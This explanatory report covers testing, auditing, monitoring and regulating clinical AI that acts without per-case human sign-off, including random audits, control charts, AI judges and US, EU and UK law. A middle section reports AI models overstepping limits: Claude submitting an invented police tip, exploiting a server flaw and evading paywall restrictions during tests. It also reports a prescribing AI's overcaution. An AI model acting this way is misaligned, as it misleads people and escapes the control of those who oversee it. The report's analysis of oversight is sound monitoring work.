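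Demanding a perfect record is also a poor test, because good systems will often fail it. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. A better test would include more cases and set beforehand how many errors are allowed, and of what kind. Renewing a blood thinner for someone with internal bleeding should count as a worse error than failing to ask for a routine blood test.

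The calculation also holds only if later cases resemble the reviewed ones. The average error rate across all drugs is a poor guide to the rate for any one drug. If a drug came up ten times without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%.

A trial may also include too few dangerous cases to show that a system catches them reliably. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the pilot can move to a later phase only if the AI agrees with the reviewing physician at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a patient who should not get the drug. These conditions are clearer than Doctronic's agreement, which lists what the company must measure but sets no pass mark. However, Nolla's first phase covers only 100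 patients. If ten of them have a hard stop and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. The company could estimate the miss rate more precisely by adding several hundred simulated patients who should be refused the drug.

### Why agreement with a doctor is not enough

An AI can agree with doctors most of the time without being able to recognise a dangerous renewal. If 3% of requests should be refused, an AI that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 97% of the time.

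Doctors and the AI can also make the same mistake, because Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. A patient might not mention that they have developed kidney disease since the last prescription, or that a hospital has told them to stop the drug. The old prescription may still look valid in Surescripts, so both the AI and the doctor would approve the renewal. The state's memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but patients could refuse both.

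Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation may also follow it, as doctors did in the experiments on automation bias. This weakens the sample-size calculation, which assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 40% of errors, an error rate of 3% is still plausible after finding none in 250 cases, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 7,500 cases.

A doctor's disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI made an error. In about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, the second doctor sided with the AI. Under Nolla's 95% pass mark, Doctronic would fail if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91% approval) and pass if approval from either doctor was enough (97%). Whoever sets a pass mark therefore has to specify whose opinion counts.

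A stronger test would have independent doctors decide from the full medical record before they see the AI's answer. Researchers would then follow the patients for several months and count side effects, hospital visits and gaps in treatment.

### Testing before patients depend on it

Much of this evidence can come from tests in which the AI's errors can't hurt anyone. The easiest such test is to run the system on an organisation's own past cases. A hospital can run it on thousands of cases quickly, including rare, dangerous ones, and already knows what happened to the patients. The cases should be local because performance varies between sites. Google's mammography system, for example, needed a new threshold in England.

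The test cases should also involve the task the system will perform. Doctronic's application to Utah relied on 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Those visits provide little evidence of whether it can judge if someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days. Past records also contain only the answers to questions that somebody asked at the time, so they can't show whether the AI would have asked better or worse ones.

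The next step is shadow deployment on live cases, as in the British chest X-ray study by Storey and colleagues. This exposes the system to the real mix of patients and to practical faults, such as records that arrive late or incomplete. If doctors can't see the output, it can't influence whether they agree with it.

Hiding the output from staff also hides urgent warnings. One of the patients who died in the Kenyan study had seen a clinician who wasn't shown the AI's red alerts. A hospital should therefore decide in advance which warnings are urgent enough to pass on, and who will receive them. Shadow deployment also can't show how staff would respond to the AI, or what would have happened to patients it would have treated differently.

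A system that interviews patients can't run entirely in the background, but a person can supervise it live. In a 2026 study by researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, 100 adults chatted by text with AMIE, Google's conversational medical AI, in the days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses, which they could then discuss with their doctor. A human supervisor watched each conversation as it happened and could stop it for reasons set in advance.

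The supervisors didn't have to stop any of the 100 conversations, but with so few, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be about 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, which is a better standard than a doctor's agreement on the day. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found its plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and cost-effective. Every patient still saw a doctor, so the study supports letting AMIE take a history under supervision but not treat anyone alone.

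### Limits and deferral

A system doesn't have to be reliable on every case if it acts only on those it handles well. One way to do this is to limit the types of case in advance, as Utah does with its drug list. Another of Utah's new pilots, August AI, will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, starting with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Each addition to such a list needs its own test, because success with allergy tablets doesn't show that a system can handle blood thinners.

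A system can also defer individual cases to a person. Some systems use fixed rules, such as deferring when two doses don't match. Others calculate a confidence score and defer when it falls below a threshold. In either case, the error rate among the cases the system keeps matters, and so does the share of cases it keeps, because a system that deferred everything would make no errors itself but would save no work.

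Doctronic deferred 28% of requests, and doctors thought 31% of those deferrals were too cautious. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the newly approved requests would be borderline ones, on which the AI has no record of acting. Reviewers should check a large sample of those approvals before they take effect, instead of relying on results from before the change. TechTarget reports that the state's AI office called the overcaution welcome in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

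Deferral works only if the system can detect that something is wrong. It won't help a patient who doesn't mention a new kidney disease, because the answers give the AI no sign of a problem. Doctors also have to be free to take the deferred cases. At 1,000 requests a day, Doctronic's doctors would get about 280, some of them from people who have already run out of pills.

### When should a system lose its autonomy?

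Under the agreement, Utah's AI office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. This power is useful, but officials have to notice a problem and decide to act, perhaps against the wishes of the company and many satisfied patients. It would be safer to agree beforehand on events that automatically restore sign-off. These could include a serious injury linked to a renewal, a new version of the AI model, the loss of access to Surescripts, or too many errors in the monthly audit.

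The threshold for "too many" errors has to be a number. Suppose the state tolerates an error rate of 0.1%, doctors audit 500 renewals a month, and sign-off returns whenever they find three or more errors. A system exactly at the limit would lose its autonomy by chance in only about 1.4% of months. If the error rate rose to 1%, sign-off would return after the first month 88% of the time, provided that the auditors recognise the errors.

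The company also needs a way to return to sign-off. Doctors who can approve renewals for 250 patients may not be able to do so for 50,000, so a service that has grown in phase three might have to stop taking requests. Its patients would then face the treatment gaps that the pilot is meant to prevent, unless Doctronic kept enough doctors on call or pharmacists could provide emergency refills.

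## How can errors be found once nobody checks every case?

An organisation that lets AI act by default can still find many of the AI's errors by re-checking a random sample of cases, testing the system on cases with known answers, and following what later happens to the people concerned. With these methods, a national service can detect a doubled error rate within weeks, but a small clinic may need two years. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they monitor it, but little published evidence shows how well they do so.

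### Why misses stay hidden

A radiologist reads each X-ray that the software flags and can correct a false alarm the same day, but nobody reads the X-rays it clears by default. A hospital that judged the software only by the X-rays its radiologists read would learn of nearly every false alarm but almost none of the misses. A patient whose tumour the software missed may come back a year later, or go to another hospital that never tells the first.

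A system is easier to check when its predictions can be compared with recorded outcomes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that predicts complications after surgery. Hospitals record whether each patient died or had a complication. No such record exists for a cleared scan or an AI-written note, so somebody has to examine it again.

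### Random audits

The basic method is a random audit.

1. A computer picks cases at random from all those the AI decided alone. If staff choose the cases, or wait for complaints, they mostly find the kinds of error they already expect.
2. A reviewer judges each case without seeing the AI's answer. The hospital should mix in some X-rays that the AI flagged, because a reviewer who knows that the AI cleared every image in the pile knows its answer.
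3. If the reviewer and the AI disagree, a second reviewer decides, also without knowing which answer came from the AI.
4. The hospital divides the number of confirmed errors by the number of cleared cases in the audit, and counts serious errors separately.

This procedure still misses errors that the first reviewer and the AI both make. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend re-examining a random sample of the cases on which the reviewer and the AI agree.

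*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that occasional, unplanned checks by clinicians are likely to miss important failures. Reviewing every message would be impractical, and tired reviewers would make mistakes. A planned sample avoids both problems if it is large enough.

### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose a system has wrongly cleared 1% of X-rays for years, and its error rate then doubles to 2%. The number of audited cases needed to detect a change from p₀ to p₁ is about

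n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to about 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, n is about 980. Auditors would expect about 10 errors in 980 cases at the old rate and 20 at the new one, and would raise the alarm if they found 16 or more.

| | Small clinic | National service |
|---|---|---|
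| X-rays cleared a year | 5,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share audited | 10% | 1% |
| Audits a year | 500 | 20,000 |
| Time to audit 980 | About two years | About 18 days |
| Extra errors in that time | 98 | 980 |

The national service finds the problem about 40 times sooner, but ten times as many patients are harmed first, because it audits a smaller share of its cases. If it audited 10%, it would find the problem in less than two days and limit the extra errors to 98, but radiologists would have to re-read 200,000 X-rays a year. The clinic could find the problem in about ten weeks by auditing everything, but that would defeat the purpose of automating the work. It would be better for 40 such clinics with the same software to pool their audits, which would match the national service's 18 days, although a fault at only one clinic would be hard to see in the pooled figures.

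These figures are optimistic. If the auditors notice only 70% of errors, they need to check about 1,400 cases instead of 980. If nobody knows the old error rate precisely, the clinic needs about 2,300 audited cases from before the change and another 2,300 from after it.

### Risky cases and later outcomes

Auditors can find more errors by sampling risky cases more heavily. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays and makes 100 errors, with 55 errors among the 1,000 X-rays that scored closest to the threshold and 45 among the other 9,000. A random audit of 500 X-rays would find about five errors. An audit of 250 from each group would find about 15.

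The hospital then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases. With 10% of cases at an error rate of 5.5% and 90% at 0.5%, the true rate is 1%, so the hospital must not report the raw sample figure of 15 in 500, or 3%. It also has to keep sampling the low-risk group, since that is where it would find mistakes the software made confidently.

Later outcomes can reveal errors that auditors miss. A screening programme can link its records to a cancer registry and count the women who develop cancer after the AI has cleared them, as researchers did in Norway and England. This takes two or three years, by which time the hospital may be using different software.

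Outcomes are harder to interpret when the AI changes them. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a correct alarm can look like a false one in the records.

In an accounts office, complaints soon reveal missing payments, but suppliers may be slower to mention that they were paid twice.

### Control charts

A hospital that waits for all 980 audit results would learn of even a sudden, severe fault only at the end. A control chart is updated after every case. One common type is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using to track disagreements between clinicians and an AI that grades other AI systems' work. A hospital could use one to track errors in cleared X-rays.

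The running total starts at zero. Each error adds 0.69 and each correct case subtracts 0.01, but the total never falls below zero. Each step is the natural log of the result's probability at a 2% error rate divided by its probability at a 1% error rate. An error is twice as likely at 2%, and ln 2 is 0.69. A correct case is slightly less likely, and ln(0.98/0.99) is −0.01.

On the chart, about 70 correct cases cancel one error. At an error rate of 1%, there are 99 correct cases for every error, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 2%, there are only 49, so the total tends to climb. If the alarm is set at a total of 4, the chart detects a doubling from 1% to 2% after about 830 audited cases on average, and a jump to 10% after about 70 audited cases. At a steady 1%, it gives a false alarm about once in 20,000 audited cases, which is close to the false alarm rate from repeating the 980-case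 test.

The expected error rate also has to reflect how difficult the patients' cases are. If a hospital opens a lung cancer clinic, its software may make more errors just because more of the X-rays are difficult. Risk-adjusted charts allow for this by giving each case its own expected error rate.

### Planted cases

Many airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of guns or bombs into the X-rays of real bags. After the screener responds, the machine shows that the threat was fake. This lets supervisors measure how many threats screeners catch without waiting for a real one.

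A hospital can do something similar by running old X-rays with confirmed tumours through its software under invented names. If the software misses one in ten, 980 planted tumours would measure that miss rate to within about two percentage points. Auditors who checked 980 randomly chosen cleared X-rays would find only two or three serious misses at the rate seen in the British shadow deployment by Storey and colleagues, which was about one in 400.

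Planted cases test only the problems the hospital thought to include. Old images can't show how the software handles a new disease or a new scanner, and the results will overstate its accuracy if it was trained on the same images. Staff also have to keep the invented patients out of the real records. Planted cases are also useful for checking auditors, because a hospital can't otherwise tell whether the auditors notice 70% of errors or 95%.

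In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey describes a December 2025 debate in which the radiologist Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which pathologists don't verify each time. The comparison supports automating the reading, but it also supports testing the AI with planted cases, because laboratories regularly run samples with known values through their blood analysers and chart the results.

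### Drift and silent updates

A system can perform badly at a new hospital from the first day. Epic, which makes electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own tests gave an AUC of at least 0.76. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* uses this as an example of how a model can seem successful when researchers test it on a population other than the one it will serve.

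Drift, a change in performance over time, affected the same model in April 2020. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report that Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts that month, after the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising many spurious alarms. The extra alarms made the fault easy to notice. If the model had started raising too few alerts instead, the hospital might have taken much longer to find out.

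Performance can also rise and fall without an obvious cause. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a system for diagnosing Covid-19 whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. Some of that variation may be chance, but a hospital that tested the system only once could have overestimated or underestimated its performance.

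A hospital can look for some kinds of drift without knowing the right answers by tracking patients' ages, the type of scanner and the share of X-rays that the software clears. If the cleared share jumps from 28% to 40% in a week, something has changed. Ali Kore and colleagues (2024) tested automatic methods for detecting such changes on chest X-rays from before and during the pandemic. The methods' performance depended heavily on the number of images, and tracking accuracy alone was a poor way to detect changes in the images. Jha's opponent in the debate, Warren Gefter, said that autonomous AI needs reliable, continuous drift detection in real time, and that this doesn't yet exist. Audits and control charts are a slower, partial substitute.

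*Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* warns that vendors update models on their own schedules, so the system in use may no longer be the one the hospital reviewed, even if the product's name is the same. A hospital can detect an update to an image classifier by running the same few hundred images through it every night. If the classifier's settings are fixed and the scores differ from earlier runs, something in the system has changed. A language model's output can vary from one run to the next without any update, so the hospital would have to compare average results over many cases.

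*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with tests that the new version must pass and a way to restore the old one. It also points out that a system can remain accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital. Suppose a national service has 100 hospitals of equal size with an error rate of 1%, and a new scanner raises the rate at one of them to 10%. The national rate rises only to 1.09%, which nobody would notice. If that hospital had its own control chart and 200 audits a year, it would discover the problem in about four months.

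### Can a second AI check the first?

People can't read everything that AI now writes. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Developers therefore use a second AI, often called a judge, to grade the first one's work.

An AI judge can help clinicians find far more errors in the same number of notes. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 notes, 100 of them with errors, and the judge flags 500 notes that include 60 of the errors. Clinicians who read those 500 could find 60 errors, while a random 500 would contain about five. But the other 40 errors would remain in notes the judge had passed, and the clinic would learn this only by also auditing a random sample of those notes.

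Judges can perform much worse than this. In one evaluation of AI advice on children's health, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, the judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when they had to give a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In a study of eight judge designs, the judges were good at noticing facts that someone had added or altered in a medical note, but little better than chance at noticing missing ones. This is a serious weakness, because omissions are among the most common errors in AI-written notes and advice. The judges did somewhat better when they checked each fact in the transcript against the note.

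More AI judges don't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same errors. In the children's health study, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians.

A judge's results also depend on its instructions. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A sudden change in a monthly error report may therefore come from the judge rather than the scribe. A clinic can check this by having the judge regrade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already marked.

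If the judge doesn't detect missing follow-up instructions, developers who use its scores to improve the scribe may choose a version that omits those instructions more often, and the scribe's scores will still rise. Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians who played no part in building the judge to test each new version separately. That seems necessary for any high-risk use. They acknowledge that many of the studies behind their argument are preprints and that nobody has yet tested whether their requirements are practical. Ordinary software can do some checks without a judge, such as verifying the arithmetic of a dose.

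### How much monitoring do hospitals do?

In a survey reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), 79% of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% said they had done so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that only 58.1% of hospitals did any such monitoring, apparently mistaking the figure for "all or most" models for the total.

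The share of hospitals that could detect a doubled error rate is probably lower than 79%. Hospitals described their own practice, about half of those surveyed replied, and a single check after launch could count as monitoring. The survey also covered only predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk. By 2025, 77% of American hospitals used generative AI, and the most common use of any AI was drafting notes from recorded visits (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Those notes are harder to monitor than risk estimates because there is no single right way to write one.

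Published studies are less encouraging. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live is too strong, because a hospital may monitor its software without describing this in a paper, and 12 studies are a small sample. Studies of AI scribes have a similar gap. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a monitoring project covering 8,527 visits that measured how long doctors spent on notes and how burnt out they felt, but not whether the notes were accurate.

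### The false tip in Philadelphia

AI companies also find some errors late, even with detailed records of what their models do. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

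*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did little harm, but no detective saw it and asked where it came from. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

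The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new safeguards blocked all the reported cases in tests, but this doesn't show that they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

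An AI search can miss errors if it doesn't cover all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems. The agent found three, but the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January. Staff noticed the omitted records in August while preparing files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Simple software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No team of people could read that many records, so AI checking was the only practical option. But a company should also verify that the search covers everything, for example by planting known incidents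 in different parts of the records.

### Who can stop the system?

Finding a fault does little good unless somebody has the authority to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiology example in which senior radiologists and safety staff can suspend the software, limit its use or require the vendor to fix it. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating their AI. Involving several groups brings in more expertise, but a hospital also needs one person on duty, including at night and on weekends, who can switch the software off without calling a meeting or asking the vendor. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at two British health service projects and found that monitoring plans and stop rules were among the less complete preparations at launch.

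A hospital can often respond to errors without switching everything off. If a new scanner causes them, the hospital can send images from that scanner to radiologists and let the software continue with the rest. If an update causes them, the hospital can go back to the previous version, provided the vendor has kept it available. Some components, such as a second AI that blocks unsafe prescriptions, are dangerous to remove, so the hospital should test what will replace them before the system goes live.

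Returning to human review requires enough staff, as with Doctronic's renewals. In a trial that Carey describes, radiologists took about 189 seconds to interpret a chest X-ray without AI. If a service's software clears 1,000 X-rays a day, reading them at that speed would take 52 extra hours a day, the work of six or seven radiologists. Normal X-rays probably take less time than average, though.

The service also has to find the patients the faulty software already cleared. In the national example, the software would have cleared 98,000 X-rays before the audit revealed the fault, and re-reading them all at the same speed would take more than 5,000 hours. If the service has logged the software version, scanner and score for each X-ray, radiologists can start with the X-rays most likely to have been wrongly cleared.

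## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

The law in the United States, the European Union and Britain doesn't require a person to approve everything an AI system does. Regulators check the safety of some medical software, and some laws require a person to make particular decisions, such as refusing to pay for treatment. The law is much less clear about who must compensate a patient when an AI system acting by default makes a mistake.

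### Software that American regulators don't review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software only if it legally counts as a medical device. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that runs a hospital's administration, keeps patient records or, under certain conditions, advises clinicians. Under the agency's guidance, revised in January 2026, software that advises clinicians is exempt from review only if it meets all four of those conditions (FDA, 2026).

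1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as those from a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

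Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. A system that diagnoses or treats by default fails the fourth, because no professional reviews its reasons before it acts. American law therefore treats most clinical AI by default as a device. (Utah's agreement with Doctronic suspends only state rules.)

Under the new guidance, software that offers only one diagnosis or treatment still counts as a device, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The change may make oversight harder, since a doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of a list has to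 think of the alternatives unaided.

The FDA still reviews software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry can't check the reasons for its advice. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid review, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't said which decisions count as urgent. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Better evidence suggests that the FDA trusts unhurried doctors too much. In Qazi's first trial, errors in the AI's advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had several minutes for each case.

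### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Most AI devices qualified by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but a chatbot that can discuss any illness has no obvious equivalent.

On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper rates risk along two axes. The first is the software's autonomy, which ranges from informing someone, to directing their action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting entirely by itself. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A risk score for heart disease would rank low on the first axis, and a system that prescribes drugs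 without supervision would rank at the top. "Supervision" is ambiguous, though, because a supervisor might have to approve each action or might only be able to stop it.

Chatbot conversations are hard to place on these axes. A chatbot may begin by giving general information and end by telling a patient what to do, and patients may be less able than doctors to recognise bad advice, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

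The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing, modelled on how doctors qualify. Benchmarking would first test the device's clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation would then test whether it works with real users and patients. Depending on the risk, a company could use old patient records, shadow deployment, actors who play patients, expert review of the device's answers or a forward-looking clinical study.

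The comparison with doctors is limited because a doctor who passes an exam can usually do simpler things that the exam left out, while an AI that names a rare disease may still omit an obvious follow-up test. The second part of the assessment therefore matters more than the first, and a system that will act alone seems to need at least a prospective study.

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Caution seems right here too, because there is little published evidence that hospitals monitor AI well. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working but don't always do it.

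Nothing in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is binding. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency hopes to publish draft guidance on generative AI by the end of September 2027.

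### Devices that reach patients first

Some devices can reach patients before the FDA authorises them. In a pilot called TEMPO, the agency agrees not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation, while a company collects data from real use. According to its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas. Two areas cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one covers chronic pain, and one covers depression and anxiety. A clinician must supervise the patient's treatment, and the device must not pose a potentially serious risk. The FDA expects the companies to apply for authorisation later, using the data they collected.

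By 21 August the FDA had chosen four companies for its TEMPO digital health devices pilot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy by phone to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency hasn't yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for these uses.

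The pilot should show what goes wrong in ordinary use, but it may not show whether the devices help. The FDA asks companies for performance goals and a plan for analysing the results, but its list of useful information doesn't include a comparison group. Depression often improves without treatment, so a company could meet its goal even if its device did nothing.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

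The EU's AI Act regulates AI more strictly the more harm it could do. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the systems perform, and to keep their logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and tell the maker.

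The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risk and autonomy, not human sign-off on every result. It can therefore allow software to clear X-rays by itself if somebody can supervise and stop it. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could train its reviewers, give them authority and warn them about automation bias, and they might still miss most of the errors.

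The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

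Systems already in use on those dates generally stay exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A hospital that buys an X-ray reader in early 2028 may never have to meet the Act's oversight duties for it, although the EU's separate medical device rules already apply. The amendments also relaxed a general duty to train staff about AI, but users of high-risk systems must still ensure that overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

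The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public bodies use to grant or reclaim benefits. However, the Act does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it would probably not cover the programs behind the Michigan and Australian scandals.

### Britain's plans

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under its general rules for medical devices, which let makers certify many low-risk programs themselves. The agency plans to move more software into higher risk classes, so that an independent body has to check it before sale. Since June 2025, makers have had to monitor their devices more closely after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days.

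In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how to divide responsibility among makers, health care organisations and individual clinicians. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test new products together to find out what evidence regulators should require.

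### Laws that require a human decision

Several American states require a human decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an insurer may use AI to review requests, but only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI must also consider the patient's own medical history, not just group data. Arizona has required medical directors to review such denials personally since July 2026. Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a human decision to refuse payment. The American Medical Association (AMA) supports physician review of these decisions (Pierce, 2026, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

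State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical costs itself. These plans cover most Americans who have insurance through a job.

A required human decision can also be nearly worthless. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. The software was a simple matching program rather than modern AI, but the process would have satisfied a law that requires only that a doctor make the decision. Regulators could ask insurers to report how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

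Outside medicine, the broadest right comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally bars fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but people can generally still have a human review the decision, give their side and contest it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score counts as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions but keeps these safeguards, along with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

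California's privacy rules contain a more detailed test of whether human involvement is real. From January 2027, businesses must follow these rules for automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In 1.2 seconds, Cigna's doctors had almost no time to consider other information.

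The right to contest a decision helps only people who know there is something to contest. Loan applicants know when they have been refused, but a patient whose X-ray was wrongly cleared by software doesn't know about the error.

### Who pays when AI harms a patient?

In the United States and Britain, an injured patient usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A doctor's care normally counts as reasonable if it meets the standard of the profession.

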